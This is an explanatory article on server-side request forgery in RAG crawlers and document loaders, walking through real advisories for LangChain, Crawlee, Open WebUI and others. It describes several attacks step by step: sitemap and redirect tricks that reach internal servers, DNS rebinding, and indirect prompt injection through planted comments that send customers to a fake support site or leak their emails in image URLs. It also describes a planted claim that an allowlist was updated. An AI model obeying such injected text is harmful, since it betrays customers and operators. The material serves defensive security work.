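# Security risks of document loaders and web crawlers in retrieval-augmented AI pipelines

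## What happens when an AI system loads documents from the web?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store and places them in a language model's input, and the model uses them to answer a question. A model on its own can draw only on its training data, so it does badly on questions about last week's price list or a company's own procedures. With RAG, the operator can supply this information by updating the store, without changing the model. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two phases. In the offline phase, software cuts documents into pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers and stores it. In the online phase, the system finds the pieces that best match a question, and the model writes an answer from them.

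The offline phase, in which the system fetches, parses, splits and indexes documents, is usually called ingestion. A document loader fetches a page or file and turns it into text. A crawler is a loader that also finds addresses in what it fetches, and fetches those too. The material can be almost anything. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives Wikipedia, Reddit and other websites as examples of public sources and hospital patient records as an example of a private one, and a single store may hold both.

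Web pages and files contain addresses, so the people who write them can influence where a loader goes next. This is a security risk because the loader often runs on a server that can reach machines the public cannot.

### One page, from address to answer

Suppose a software company runs a help-desk chat assistant that answers customers' questions from the company's manual at docs.example.com. Technical writers edit the manual, an outside firm hosts it, and customers can comment under each page. Every night a crawler re-reads the whole site to keep the assistant up to date. The crawler runs on a rented cloud machine inside the company's private network because the document store is there. The network also contains a staff wiki and an administration panel for customer accounts.

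The crawler finds the manual's page on resetting a password through the site's sitemap, an XML file in which a site lists its pages or further sitemaps. The operator entered only the sitemap's address, so whoever can edit the sitemap chooses where the crawler goes next. The basic example in Google's *Build and submit a sitemap* has a single entry, with the page's address and the date of its last change. LangChain, which publishes a popular library for building such assistants, has a sitemap loader that by default follows sitemaps listed inside other sitemaps to a depth of 10. According to the sitemap protocol's *Frequently asked questions*, every address in a sitemap must be on the sitemap's own host. But a malicious author can ignore this rule, and a crawler enforces it only if a programmer has written the check. LangChain's loader skips other domains by default, except when the sitemap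 is a file on the local disk.

To connect to docs.example.com, the crawler needs a numeric address, which it gets by querying the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Whoever controls the domain's DNS records chooses that address and can change it between crawls.

The crawler then connects to that IP address and requests the page. The server normally sends the page, but it can instead send an HTTP redirect, a reply telling the client to request a different URL. *HTTP redirects* (daniel.haxx.se, 2016) explains that the reply gives the new URL in a header named Location. Code 301 marks the move as permanent and 302 as temporary. Most clients follow redirects automatically. Requests, a common Python library for fetching pages, does so by default for every type of request except HEAD, which asks for a page's headers without its content (Requests documentation, *Redirection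 and History*). The library also records each redirect, so a programmer can check afterwards whether the crawler ended up somewhere unexpected, though probably nobody checks when the job runs unattended.

Next the loader downloads the page, strips the markup and keeps the text. The page can contain links, images and embedded files, which may come from the page's author or from customers who wrote comments. A crawler that follows links may request any of them next, while a loader that works only from the sitemap ignores them.

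Splitting and indexing normally add no new destinations. The software cuts the text into passages, converts each into an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together) and saves it in a database. The operator could read the loaded text at this point, but not if the job runs overnight while they are asleep.

The next day a customer asks how to reset a password. The system converts the question into an embedding too, compares it with the stored embeddings and picks the few closest passages. In the notation of Arzanipour and colleagues, the retriever maps a question *q* and a store *D* to a set of passages *D_q*, and the model's answer is *y = G(q, D_q)*. The model receives the question and the passages as one combined input, regardless of who wrote them. The model can also choose web addresses to be loaded. It can put a link or an image in its reply, which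 the customer's browser may load, and if the assistant has a tool for fetching pages, the model supplies the address for that too.

Of all the addresses in this chain, the operator chose exactly one.

### Addresses that outsiders cannot reach

An internal address is a network address reachable only from the machine itself or from its private network. The internet standards document *Address Allocation for Private Internets* (Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) lists the best-known ones, in three blocks that any organisation may use internally without asking permission: addresses beginning with 10, with 172.16 to 172.31, and with 192.168. Its examples of suitable machines include cash registers and airport arrival displays. A machine with such an address can communicate with everything else inside the organisation but has no direct connection to the outside, and routers between organisations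 should refuse to forward its traffic.

The same IP address can therefore lead to different machines depending on where a request starts. If the staff wiki is at 10.0.0.8, an outsider who enters that address in a browser reaches whatever machine has it on their own network, or nothing. The nightly crawler requests the same address from inside the organization's network and gets the wiki.

Two other kinds of internal address matter for crawlers. A machine uses loopback addresses, which begin with 127, to connect to itself, so administrators often attach sensitive tools to them. Link-local addresses, which begin with 169.254, work only on the immediate network link. IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), the official register of these address blocks, lists loopback, link-local and private addresses as not globally reachable.

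Rekhter and colleagues proposed this to save scarce addresses, and their document states that it does not address security. Still, a company might leave its staff wiki without a password if only staff machines can connect to it. The risk is reasonable until one of those machines starts acting on instructions from outsiders.

The internal address on a cloud machine that most attracts attackers is the metadata endpoint, where the machine can read its own settings and temporary credentials. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle typically all use the same address for it, 169.254.169.254, so an attacker does not have to guess. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* explains that the address is valid only from the machine itself. The endpoint replies in plain text, which document loaders are built to process, and a request for a general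 heading returns a list of the items under it.

Amazon's instance metadata service gives software temporary, frequently rotated credentials so that developers don't have to write permanent ones into the code, according to AWS's *Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) v2*. However, packetmischief.ca's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes Amazon's warning that the metadata is open to "potentially any software running on the instance", which includes a crawler running there. Under the older version of the service, an ordinary page request can read the data. The newer version first requires a token, which a program obtains with a different type of request that page loaders do not normally send. Amazon is making the newer version the default, but machines from before mid-2024 may still accept the old kind of request.

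*AgentLens* (2026) documents a flaw in the coding assistant Aider, whose scraper requested a metadata address that a project's README file described as internal documentation.

### Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack that makes a server send a request of the attacker's choosing to a place the attacker cannot reach directly. MITRE's *CWE-918*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the weakness as a server retrieving an address supplied by another component without checking that the request goes where it should.

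The textbook case of server-side request forgery does not involve AI. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, describes a website that fetches any image whose address a visitor supplies. If a visitor instead supplies an address on the server's own machine that the visitor cannot reach directly, the server connects to it and passes the response back.

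The help-desk crawler has the same weakness. An attacker who gains access to the sitemap can add the staff wiki's address, but the wiki's text goes into the document store rather than back to the attacker. LangChain warns on the page for its sitemap loader that the attacker may not get the data at once, but that it could leak into downstream systems, for instance when the loader feeds an index. The attacker can then pose as a customer and ask the assistant about the wiki's contents. This is less certain to work than the image trick because it depends on whether the retriever picks the right passage for the attacker's question. But the stolen text stays in the store until somebody removes it, and any customer might come across it.

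Some requests do damage even if nobody reads the reply. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a deliberately vulnerable ticket-selling assistant whose administration interface listened only on the loopback address. In one attack scenario, a request deletes a user account and returns an empty page. MITRE also lists port scanning, in which an attacker uses the server to find out which internal machines respond. MITRE rates server-side request forgery (SSRF) as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products and its prevalence in web servers as undetermined, but the entry gives no counts to support either label.

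The general pattern has an older name in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate access on their behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which he calls nearly true. At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, users could run a shared compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had special permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

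In Hardy's diagnosis, the code that wrote the debugging file was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to keep them apart. A crawler is in much the same position. Code that fetches every address in a sitemap is fairly harmless on a student's laptop. If a company runs the same code inside its private network, the crawler uses the company's access to fetch whatever addresses the sitemap's author lists. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the catalogue's entry for confused deputies, notes that the request appears to the receiving system to come from the trusted program, so a firewall that would have stopped the attacker lets it through.

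A language model can also act as the deputy. In the ticket-selling assistant, the attacker got the model to pass an internal address to its fetching tool. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that susceptibility varied considerably among the seven models they tested. They argue that the vulnerability usually comes from a tool that will fetch anything, rather than from the model. The nightly crawler supports their argument, since it can go wrong before a model reads anything.

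### Three different harms

Loading documents from the web can go wrong in three ways, and a defence against one may not protect against the others. The loader can access a source it shouldn't, as when the crawler reads the staff wiki. It can bring back hostile text from a permitted source. A request can also carry private data out.

Hostile text often takes the form of indirect prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in fetched content. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit Greshake and colleagues with extending prompt injection from messages that an attacker types to text that the model picks up during normal operation. In the running example, someone leaves a comment under the password page telling the assistant to send customers to a different "support" site. The crawler collects the comment along with the manual, and the next day the retriever passes it to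 the model. The operator had approved every address the crawler fetched. *Cuckoo Attack* (2025) describes similar real-world cases, including Bing Chat acting on prompts in HTML comments, which are invisible to someone viewing the page, and attackers corrupting RAG systems through editable sites such as Wikipedia. Hostile text can also be a false statement, for instance about how to reset a password, that the model repeats.

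Exfiltration means carrying private data out of a system, and an attacker can do this by having the data placed in a URL. Suppose the planted comment contains instructions for the model to end its reply with an image from the attacker's site and to append the customer's email address to the image's URL. When the customer's browser loads the image, the attacker's server receives the email address as part of the request, regardless of what it sends back. Blocking internal addresses wouldn't help, because the image's URL points to an ordinary public website.

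### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist permits only the destinations it names. For the nightly crawler, it could have a single entry, docs.example.com, which would block the staff wiki, the metadata endpoint and everything else. MITRE recommends this approach when the operator knows in advance which destinations the program needs, and MDN advises applying the list to redirects as well as to the first address. But someone has to write the list, and the loader's code does not show what belongs on it. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tests the security of code written by AI agents, found that agents secure code against SSRF less often than against any other family of flaws. In one of its tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol restored a fetching function that passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests because it would read any file on the server's disk. The policy on which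 files the server may read for a client was not visible from inside the function. An allowlist also does not protect against hostile comments on an approved page.

A blocklist permits everything except what it names. It suits a crawler that has to cover the open web, where nobody could list every acceptable site. MITRE rates the method as moderately effective and acknowledges that attackers can often get around it, though it may be the strongest option available. One difficulty is making the list complete. IANA's register has some two dozen entries, so a programmer who blocks only the three well-known private address ranges has left out loopback and the metadata endpoint. IPv6, the newer address system, has its own register. Hardy describes the same problem with file names. He points out that the compiler could have checked for the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files,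 and somebody would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

An allowlist is more secure in the program's code than in the model's instructions. In one version of the ticket-selling assistant, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian wrote the allowlist into the model's instructions and told the model to refuse anything else. Their planted review then claimed that a policy update had added the internal address to the list. Such a claim cannot change a list in the program's code, nor can it change egress control, a rule enforced by the network on which destinations a program may contact. LangChain recommends this kind of network restriction, advising that crawlers should generally have no network access to internal servers.

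## How can a link or a sitemap send a crawler to an internal server?

The most direct way to send a crawler to an address its operator did not approve is to put that address in something the crawler reads. A customer can post a link in a comment under the manual's password page, and anyone who can edit the sitemap can add an address to it. To prevent this, crawling libraries often have a rule that keeps the crawler on the site where it started. The rule works like an allowlist whose only entry the library takes from the start address. LangChain has such a rule in both its link crawler and its sitemap loader, but between 2023 and 2026 researchers reported four flaws in which the rule was missing or failed.

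### Links that lead off the site

LangChain's link crawler, the RecursiveUrlLoader, fetches a page, follows its links and saves the text of everything it fetches as documents. The default depth is 2, which in the code covers the start page and the pages it links to, so a planted link works only if it is on the start page. But the operator of the help-desk assistant would probably have to raise the limit to cover the whole manual, and then a link planted in a comment under almost any page would work. The prevent_outside option, on by default, makes the crawler ignore links to other sites.

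The first of the four flaws is CVE-2023-46229 (a CVE is a numbered public record of a software flaw). According to the official description, reproduced by the security company Tenable, LangChain versions before 0.0.317 allowed server-side request forgery through the RecursiveUrlLoader because it could crawl from an external server to an internal one. This is the basic form of the attack, in which a public page contains an internal address.

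Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the flaw but describes it in a different loader, SitemapLoader, which loads every page that a sitemap lists. When Unit 42 reported the flaw to LangChain in October 2023, this loader passed each listed address to the HTTP library without filtering. In Unit 42's hypothetical scenario, a malicious sitemap lists an intranet page meant only for employees, which might contain social security numbers or home addresses. Unit 42 says a badly designed internal service might even let the attacker run commands.

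The fixes support Unit 42's account. *Sitemap specify default filter url* (Yurtsev and Gruevski, 2023) gave SitemapLoader its first domain rule. The other code change linked to the CVE mostly adds a security note to RecursiveUrlLoader, which already had `prevent_outside` switched on. The official CVE description therefore seems to name the wrong file, or at least omit the one that changed most.

LangChain's link crawler could load pages from some other domains, although LangChain wrote in the new security note that it would by default load only addresses on the same domain as the start address. NVD's *CVE-2024-0243 Detail* (2024), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a crawler that starts at example.com with the prevent_outside option on and still downloads a page from example.completely.different. LangChain's older code, of which Hugging Face hosts a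 copy, ignored a link only if it did not start with the text of the base address, so it accepted this one, whose name begins with the letters "example.com".

### Why comparing text fails

Two years later the same mistake came to light in the JavaScript version of LangChain, as CVE-2026-26019. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-26019* reproduces the advisory, which gives a clearer example of a lookalike address:

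| | Address where the crawl starts | Link planted by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | `https://example.com` | `https://example.com.attacker.com` |
| Scheme | https | https |
| Host | example.com | example.com.attacker.com |
| Port | 443 (the default) | 443 (the default) |

The faulty test compares the two addresses from the left and accepts the link because the first 19 characters match. But the right-hand end of a host name determines who controls it. Anyone who registers attacker.com can put anything in front of it, including "example.com", without asking the owner of example.com. A program can avoid this error by parsing both addresses into scheme, host and port, then comparing the whole host names, which differ here.

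The text test also accepts addresses with the wrong port. For example, example.com:9999 passes, although it leads to a different program on the same machine, possibly an administration tool. In LangChain's test for the corrected Python code, reproduced in Supermodel's *test_prevent_outside()*, the link extractor receives six links from a page on foobar.com and should keep only one. The old text comparison would have kept four: the correct one, two lookalike hosts, and the right host on the wrong port.

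In the Python fix, LangChain compares the parsed host and port first and then applies the old text test to the whole address. The text test still catches a change from https to http and lets an operator confine the crawl to one folder. The JavaScript fix compares the scheme, host and port as a unit, which browser programmers call the origin. Ending the base address with a slash, as the current Python crawler normally does, is a much smaller change that would also have stopped both lookalikes, because neither example.completely.different nor example.com.attacker.com has a slash in that position.

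A lookalike link takes the crawler only to the attacker's server. To reach an internal server, the attacker can make the lookalike name resolve to an internal address or answer with an HTTP redirect to one. According to the advisory, a page could also link directly to the metadata endpoint or a private address, and the crawler would fetch it without restriction. This seems doubtful when the rule is on, because a link to 169.254.169.254 does not start with "https://example.com", so even the faulty test should reject it. Direct links probably matter most for operators who turned the rule off, for example to crawl the open web.

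The fix added a blocklist, which the JavaScript crawler checks before every request. It covers the private, loopback and link-local ranges, their IPv6 equivalents, schemes other than http and https, and a list of metadata endpoints that no setting can unblock. One of these endpoints, 100.100.100.200, lies outside all the address ranges on the list, so blocking only those ranges would miss it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26019* gives 1.1.14 as the first fixed version. According to the advisory, users who could not upgrade could either avoid crawling pages that strangers can edit or run the crawler on a network with no access to internal services.

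### Strangers on the same host

Even a correct comparison shows only that two addresses are on the same host. LangChain acknowledges in its security note that the rule reduces the risk of server-side request forgery but does not eliminate it. The note gives the example of a host with two sites, Alice's and Bob's, in separate folders. A malicious link on Alice's site can make the crawler send a request to a function of Bob's site, and the rule allows it because both sites are on the same host.

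This could easily happen to the help-desk crawler. If the outside firm keeps several clients' manuals on one host, a comment in the company's own manual can send the crawler to another client's manual. The crawler would then index that client's instructions, and the assistant might repeat them. The operator can narrow the rule by including the manual's folder in the base address, but that doesn't help with links within the manual, such as a link that triggers an action on the site when a program requests it.

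### Sitemaps inside sitemaps

A large site can split its sitemap into several files and list them in an index. According to Website Spec, an online guide to building websites, one index can list up to 50,000 sitemaps. A crawler that supports indexes has to fetch these files before it has the site's list of pages.

LangChain's function for reading a sitemap handles page entries in one loop and nested sitemaps in another. The page loop compares each entry's scheme and host with those of the original sitemap, drops the entries that differ, and lists the rest to fetch later. The nested sitemap loop fetches each file immediately, without comparing anything, and then reads it in the same way.

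NVD's *CVE-2026-72848 Detail* (August 2026) reports that langchain-community's SitemapLoader applies restrict_to_same_domain, the option operators set to confine the loader's requests, only to page entries and not to nested sitemaps. The loader also does not check whether a nested sitemap's address is private, loopback or link-local. VulnCheck's CVE record, *langchain-community SitemapLoader Does Not Apply restrict_to_same_domain to Nested Sitemap Index Entries* (2026), credits George Chen with reporting the flaw and lists every version of the package up to 0.4.2 as affected. It also marks the package as already unsupported when the flaw received its CVE number.

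Suppose an attacker can edit the sitemap at docs.example.com. The loader drops the entry if they list the staff wiki at 10.0.0.8 as a page, but connects to the wiki if they list that address as a nested sitemap.

It is less clear what happens to the wiki's reply. According to NVD, the loader parses the fetched content and includes it in the documents it returns, so the internal response reaches whoever called the loader. LangChain's source code suggests that much less gets out. The loader searches the reply for sitemap entries and discards the rest. It then loads any listed pages that pass the domain check and returns the text of those pages, not of the file that listed them. An ordinary wiki page has no sitemap entries, so none of its text should reach the document store this way. An internal file in sitemap format could leak some information, such as the addresses of unpublished pages on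 docs.example.com.

This affects how serious the flaw is, because VulnCheck's severity score is based only on the loss of confidential data. But the loader sends the request in either case, and the request alone can do harm, as with the ticket-selling assistant.

### Three years with the same gap

In October 2023, Yurtsev and Gruevski added the domain check to the loop for page entries but did not change how the loader handles nested sitemaps. The only test they added confirms that a helper function extracts the scheme and host correctly from four addresses, so it would have passed wherever the check was placed, or with no check at all.

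NVD's *CVE-2024-2965* (2024) describes another flaw, triggered by a sitemap that lists itself as a nested sitemap. The loader kept fetching it until Python reached its limit on nested function calls and the process crashed. GitLab's *CVE-2024-2965* (2024) adds that the repeated requests can use up the server's network connections, and lists versions below 0.2.5 as affected. This attack doesn't reach an internal server, but it can stop the nightly crawl, leaving the assistant with an outdated manual.

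LangChain's current code stops at a depth of 10, which prevents the crash. The change that added this limit edited the line just after the one that fetches a nested sitemap, but left the fetch itself unchecked. The loader needs both a depth limit and a domain check, because a sitemap that lists itself is on the right domain, and an internal address in the first index is well within the depth limit. The loader also keeps no record of which sitemaps it has read. If a sitemap lists itself once, the loader fetches it ten more times, and each of its pages appears in the results ten times.

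GitbookLoader, a loader in the same package for documentation sites hosted on GitBook, handles all of this better than SitemapLoader. It uses a single function to check the scheme and domain of the starting address, every nested sitemap and every page. It also keeps track of which sitemaps it has read. So LangChain's developers knew how to write the check that SitemapLoader needed.

The check would also cause most operators little trouble, because Google's *Manage your sitemaps with a sitemap index file* already requires nested sitemaps to be on the same site as the index, unless the owner has set up cross-site submission. According to Search Engine Land, the original sitemap protocol had a similar restriction to ensure that whoever could modify a sitemap also owned the addresses in it. Google can relax this because it has site owners verify that they own each domain. A company running its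 own crawler usually has no such records, so it has more reason than Google to be strict.

### When the sitemap is a local file

LangChain's security note for SitemapLoader lists only one exception to the same-domain rule: by default, the loader does not apply the rule when the sitemap is a local file. An operator who read the note would have no reason to suspect that nested sitemaps are also an exception.

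The operator can't switch the restriction on for a local sitemap, although the words "by default" suggest otherwise. The code checks domains only when the sitemap is not a local file, so setting restrict_to_same_domain to True has no effect on a local one. LangChain mentions this in its description of the option. Presumably, the code skips the check because a file on disk has no domain to compare the entries with.

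This makes it risky to load a sitemap from a local copy. Suppose the outside firm's sitemap is often slow to load, so an engineer at the software company saves a copy on the crawler's disk and points the loader at it. If someone has added the staff wiki to the sitemap as an ordinary page, the loader now fetches the wiki. This time the wiki's text goes into the document store, because the loader treats it as a page.

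For such cases LangChain recommends filter_urls, a list of patterns that a page's address must match. It warns that an unescaped dot in a pattern stands for any character. It doesn't mention that the loader only checks whether the pattern matches the beginning of the address, so a pattern that ends right after docs.example.com also accepts docs.example.com.attacker.com, the same mistake as in the link crawler. Adding a slash after the host name solves this. But the filter, like the domain check, covers only page entries, so the loader still fetches any nested sitemap listed in the file.

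### Crawlee's sitemaps and robots.txt

Crawlee for Python, a general crawling library, had the same gap as LangChain, according to OSV's *GHSA-3r75-xc34-5f44* (2026), a May 2026 advisory in a database of open-source software flaws. Crawlee accepted addresses from sitemaps and from robots.txt, a file that gives crawlers instructions and can name a site's sitemaps, without comparing their hosts with the site's. A sitemap on example.com could therefore add an internal administration page to the crawler's queue.

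Nested sitemaps were more dangerous because their addresses skipped a check that limited ordinary page entries to http and https. Crawlee passed them directly to the component that sends requests. Three of Crawlee's four such components refuse other schemes anyway, but the fourth uses libcurl, a library that supports many older protocols. With that component, a line in a sitemap could make the crawler read a file on its own disk or send commands to an unprotected database on the internal network. In the worst case, those commands let the attacker run code on the database's machine.

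The attack works only if the crawler uses sitemaps, the attacker controls a sitemap or robots.txt file, and the crawler's network allows the connection. The destination must also accept requests without credentials, because Crawlee doesn't send it any. This rules out protected administration panels and the newer version of Amazon's metadata service.

OSV classifies the flaw as blind, meaning the attacker cannot read the replies, because Crawlee saves what it fetches only locally. The advisory makes an exception for applications that show the collected text to other people, such as a public summariser. A RAG system is one of these applications, since an attacker can ask the help-desk assistant about whatever the crawler has stored. Assessing the library alone will therefore tend to understate the risk to a RAG system.

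Crawlee 1.7.0 fixes the flaw in two places. The code that reads sitemaps and robots.txt now drops addresses on other hosts and addresses with unusual schemes, and the components that send requests also check the scheme. The advisory's claim that each layer would catch a future mistake in the other holds only for schemes. The components that send requests don't check the host, so they wouldn't block an address on another host if a later change bypassed the host filter.

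The stricter default also breaks some legitimate setups. If a company keeps its sitemap index on sitemaps.example.com and its pages on www.example.com, Crawlee now ignores those pages until the operator chooses a looser setting. An operator in a hurry might choose the setting that allows every host, which brings back the original problem.

### A rule on one path and not on another

In CVE-2024-0243 and CVE-2026-26019, the code checked the links it was meant to restrict but compared text instead of hosts. In CVE-2026-72848, SitemapLoader's comparison is sound but covers only one of the loader's two ways of making network requests. Crawlee's scheme check likewise covered page entries but not nested sitemaps.

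Scrapy, another Python library for building crawlers, had a similar gap. According to its release notes, reproduced on pkgsrc.se, Scrapy now enforces its list of allowed domains for all requests. It previously enforced the list only for requests from a spider's callbacks, the functions a user writes to process each page.

The same thing can happen between two versions of a product. LangChain fixed the text comparison in its Python crawler in 2024 but not in its JavaScript crawler until 2026. It then added a blocklist of internal addresses to the JavaScript crawler, but the published source code for the Python crawler has no equivalent.

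Such gaps are easy to overlook because the unguarded request rarely looks like a visit to a new destination. A programmer writing code to fetch nested sitemaps is likely to think of it as finishing reading the original sitemap. But an attacker can exploit an unguarded request for a sitemap just as well as one for a page.

A safer design is to check the address in the code that sends the request, because every path goes through it. SitemapLoader fetches pages and nested sitemaps with the same function, so one check there would have covered both. To keep the crawl on one site, that function would need to know which site is being crawled, but a blocklist of internal addresses doesn't need this information. The 2026 fix for the JavaScript crawler follows the safer design and validates the address before every fetch. Less than a month later, OSV's *GHSA-mphv-75cg-56wg* (2026) recorded a way around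 the fix through HTTP redirects, and LangChain closed that gap in version 1.1.18.

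## Why is it not enough to check an address before fetching it?

After the fix for CVE-2026-26019, LangChain's JavaScript crawler compared every URL with a blocklist before fetching it. The blocklist covered internal addresses, but the crawler could still reach one because the address it checked was not always the address it contacted.

To load a URL, software looks up the host name in DNS and connects to the IP address it gets back, and it repeats this for every HTTP redirect. A check that runs once, at the start, covers only the first URL and the first DNS answer. The HTTP client usually parses the URL and looks up the host name again itself, and it follows redirects without rerunning the check. Security researchers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, because something changes between the check and the use.

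### One redirect, step by step

Suppose the operator of the help-desk assistant lets the crawler follow links from the manual to other public websites, because the manual often refers customers to browser makers' instructions. The crawler checks each address before fetching it and refuses internal ones. An attacker posts a comment under the password page with a link to their own site, tips.example.net.

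1. The crawler finds the link and runs the check on it.
2. The check looks up tips.example.net in DNS, gets an ordinary public address and approves the link.
3. The crawler's HTTP client connects to the attacker's server and requests the page.
4. The server replies with code 302 and a Location header containing http://10.0.0.8/, the address of the staff wiki.
5. The client follows the redirect automatically and connects to the wiki from inside the private network. The check does not run again.
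6. The client returns the wiki's page as the result of the original request, and the crawler saves its text in the document store.

If the attacker had posted the wiki's own address, the crawler would have refused it in step 2. The redirect adds very little work, and the attacker doesn't need a server for it, since public redirect services will forward a visitor to any URL. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-27795* uses one of these services in its example.

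LangChain's JavaScript crawler checked a link's address but then followed redirects without checking where they led (CVE-2026-27795). According to Docker Scout, restricting the crawler to one site is not enough to prevent this, though it makes the attack harder because the planted link must lead to a page on that site that redirects elsewhere. Version 1.1.18 turns off automatic redirects, checks each redirect's destination before requesting it, and limits the number of redirects. The text of OSV's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) gives the fixed version as 1.1.8, apparently a typo, which would lead an operator relying on it to conclude that the vulnerable version 1.1.14 was safe.

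### The same mistake in other libraries

In April 2026 the flaw turned up in LangChain's HTMLHeaderTextSplitter, which cuts a web page into passages at its headings. One of its functions, split_text_from_url, downloads the page first. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41481*, this function checked the URL but then let the Requests library follow redirects unchecked. LangChain fixed this in version 1.1.2 of its langchain-text-splitters package. An operator reviewing a pipeline for code that makes network requests could easily miss the splitter, because few people would expect it to fetch anything.

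NVD adds that data leaks only if the application shows the resulting documents, or something derived from them, to the person who supplied the URL. Applications that don't show this material to users are not directly at risk. The help-desk assistant does show it, because it uses its documents to answer customers.

The developers of praisonaiagents, a Python library for building AI agents, needed two attempts to protect its web_crawl tool. At first, the tool's default fetching code did not check the host, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-40160*. Version 1.5.128 checked the first URL but still followed redirects automatically. OSV's *CVE-2026-55525* (2026) describes this second flaw and lists 1.6.58 as the version that fixes it.

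*CVE-2026-55525*, published by the security company SecureLayer7, describes a test of the flaw. The tool refuses a direct request to a loopback address, but returns a secret string from that address when the request goes through a public redirect service. For users who can't upgrade, SecureLayer7 suggests keeping the setting for local crawling off and blocking internal addresses at the network level. Only the network block would help, because the attack works even with the setting off.

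SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55524* notes that another file in the same package already turned off automatic redirects, and the fix copies that method. That record and Debian's *CVE-2026-55523* also cover the redirect flaw in web_crawl, so three CVE numbers largely represent one mistake. Counting CVEs can therefore overstate how common these flaws are.

### Twelve advisories for one product

Open WebUI is a chat platform that organisations run on their own servers. When a user submits a web address, the platform loads the page so that the model can answer from it. GCVE's *GHSA-C6XV-RCVW-V685* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, reports that in December 2025 the platform passed submitted URLs to its loader without any check, so anyone with an account could read internal pages. The developers fixed this in version 0.6.37, but by September 2026 they had needed five more releases to deal with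 what that fix missed.

| Version | What it fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6.37 | No check on URLs submitted for retrieval (CVE-2025-65958) | IPv6 addresses, some reserved IPv4 ranges, redirects |
| 0.9.0 | IPv6 addresses and reserved ranges (CVE-2026-45331) | Redirects, internal addresses in NAT64 form |
| 0.9.5 | Redirects in five functions (CVE-2026-45401); URLs that two parsers read differently (CVE-2026-45400) | Redirects in a sixth function and in the browser-based loader |
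| 0.9.6 | Redirects in the sixth function (CVE-2026-54008) and in the browser-based loader (CVE-2026-54018) | Other requests by the browser, changing DNS answers |
| 0.11.0 | Other requests by the browser (CVE-2026-70479); changing DNS answers outside the browser (CVE-2026-54020); NAT64 (CVE-2026-70485) | Changing DNS answers in the browser, redirects if the operator enables them, an internal Azure address |
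| 0.11.1 | Changing DNS answers in the browser (CVE-2026-87996); redirects if the operator enables them (CVE-2026-88001); the Azure address (CVE-2026-87999) | Any internal address missing from the blocklist |

The redirect flaws lasted so long mainly because the developers repaired one function at a time. Open WebUI had a shared checking function, validate_url, but many functions called it and then fetched the URL in their own way. GCVE's *GHSA-RH5X-H6PP-CJJ6* (2026) lists five functions that followed redirects after a single check, and credits a different person with finding each. One of these functions ran whenever a chat message included an image URL, so any user could trigger it in an ordinary chat.

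The sixth function downloads a user's profile picture when they log in through an outside identity provider, such as Google. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2690* (2026) reports a full test by Matteo Panzeri, who set up his own identity provider, a redirecting server and an internal server that held a random string. After the login, the attacker's profile picture contained the string in encoded form. This is stronger evidence than a reading of the code because every step ran against the real version 0.9.5. The developers had already added a check to this function in 0.9.0, and they had to repair it again in 0.11.0 because DNS answers can change.

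Version 0.9.5 of Open WebUI also made following redirects depend on a setting. Operators have good reason to enable it, since websites often redirect visitors from an old address to a new one, and a loader that refuses all redirects will miss those pages. But Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-88001* (2026) reports that with the setting on, Open WebUI did not apply its address rules to redirect destinations.

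Miggo's *CVE-2026-88001* explains how this could happen even after Open WebUI's developers had added protection at a lower level. For one of the two HTTP libraries that Open WebUI uses, they had put the address check into the component that looks up host names. A redirect to a numeric address needs no lookup, so the check never ran. With the other library, the operator's list of forbidden hosts applied only to the first URL. In version 0.11.1, the developers moved the checks to code that runs for every request, including each redirect.

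### DNS answers that change after the check

Even without a redirect, a host name can resolve to one address during the check and another when the client connects. In DNS rebinding, the attacker registers a domain and runs the DNS server that answers for it. The server first returns a public address, which passes the check, and marks the answer as not to be cached. When the HTTP client looks up the name again to connect, the server returns an internal address. The URL stays the same, so comparing URLs doesn't detect the change.

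According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3647* (2026), this attack worked against every fetch in Open WebUI that a user could trigger and that relied on the URL check. OSV calls the check "an opinion about a past lookup". The attacker has to get the two answers in the right order, which they can influence but not fully control. However, a failed attempt has few consequences for them, and they can presumably try again.

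The developers probably knew about the problem. GCVE's *GHSA-8W7Q-Q5JP-JVGX* (2026) includes a researcher's copy of the checking function with a comment, apparently from the original, that the code is technically still vulnerable to DNS rebinding because the developers did not control the LangChain loader that made the connection. They took control of it in version 0.11.0, and the code now looks up the name once and connects to the address it has checked. The first version of this protection covered only the retrieval loader, and the other functions again stayed vulnerable until someone reported each one.

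The two lookups can be hours apart. PraisonAI, the project behind praisonaiagents, lets users name a URL that the server notifies when a job finishes. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55537* reports that the server checked this URL when the user submitted the job and looked up its host again minutes or hours later. The check also accepted any name whose first lookup failed. The nightly crawler would have the same weakness if it checked the whole sitemap at midnight and then fetched the pages until morning.

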